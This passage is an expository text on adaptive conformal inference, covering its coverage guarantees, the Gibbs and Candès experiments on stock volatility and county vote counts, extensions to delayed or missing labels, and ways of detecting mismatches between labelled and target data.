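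The guarantee needs no assumption about how the target changes. If the working rate falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next result is a success and the rate rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and the rate falls. The rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses), with t = T.

Since the left-hand side is limited, the share of misses has to approach α. It differs from α by at most

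(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the worst-case deviation is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000.

Adaptive conformal inference guarantees the long-run share of misses, but not the coverage of any particular prediction. A method that gave infinite intervals nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also have 90% long-run coverage. After a sudden change, adaptive conformal inference may miss repeatedly before it adjusts. Starting from a working rate of 0.1, it could miss 23 times in a row before its interval became infinite.

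Gibbs and Candès do prove a result about coverage at single steps, for a target that switches between hidden states and a method that has run long enough to settle. The average squared difference between actual and intended coverage is at most

L(1 + γ)Δ/γ + Lγ/2,

where Δ is the average change per step in the ideal working rate and L limits how sharply coverage depends on the rate. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the sets less stable. If L is 1 and Δ is 0.00001, the best step size is about 0.0045 and the bound allows a typical error of about 7 points. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a method that adapts to the size of the shift automatically, and bounds its coverage over short periods without assuming hidden states.

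Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily stock volatility. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed error rate clearly failed on them, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage over two-year periods varied no more than chance would explain. But when they changed the score by no longer dividing each error by the predicted volatility, coverage moved much further from 90%, even with adaptation.

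They also predicted vote totals in about 3,000 American counties in the 2020 presidential election. Eastern counties tend to report before western ones, so the early results are not a random sample of the country. They reproduced this by ordering the counties by time zone. Coverage with a fixed rate dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while coverage with an adaptive rate stayed close to 90%.

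### Adapting with delayed labels

The original method needs each label before the next prediction. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study forecasts whose outcomes become known τ steps later. They show that the method then behaves like τ interleaved sequences, each updating once every τ steps. The long-run bound becomes about τ times as large. With a delay of 30 steps, bringing the worst-case deviation down to 1.8 points takes 300,000 steps instead of 10,000.

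The bound for single steps now depends on how much the target changes during the delay. In the calculation above, 30 steps of change in the same direction would raise the typical error the bound allows from 7 points to about 16, even with the best step size.

El Halabi and Brandt therefore compare the delay with how long past errors remain informative. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.95, the correlation between errors ten steps apart is 0.60, but at 40 steps it is only 0.13. In their simulations, this comparison predicted performance well when the errors themselves were correlated, but less reliably when only their sizes were correlated.

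Some labels may never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers a system that can't track every prediction until its outcome is known and must choose which ones to follow and for how long. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the developer sees a label only on request, and handles delays by running several copies of the method in turn.

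### What the sample can reveal

A developer can detect some mismatches from data that are already available, but others require new labels:

| Problem | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Selection by recorded inputs | Compare the labelled cases with a random sample of target inputs |
| Selection by the outcome or by unrecorded factors | Obtain labels for a random sample of the unlabelled cases |
| Labels that arrive sooner for some outcomes | Compare early and late labels in a group old enough for all outcomes to be known |
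| Drift while the labels were collected | Compare older scores with newer ones |
| A change in the answers after calibration | Check coverage on new labels as they arrive |
| Labels that disappear because of the model's advice | Withhold the advice at random in a few cases |

When selection depends on the outcome, no analysis of the labelled cases can replace the new labels. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a stated risk of 70%, 35 have no label. If all 35 are ill, the stated risk is correct. If 19 of them are ill, the true risk is 54%, and the model is overconfident. The labelled data are the same in both situations, so without an assumption about the unlabelled patients, the true risk could be anywhere from 35% to 70%.

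A few extra labels can distinguish between these two possibilities. If only 19 of the 35 patients were ill, the chance that five chosen at random would all be ill is less than 5%.
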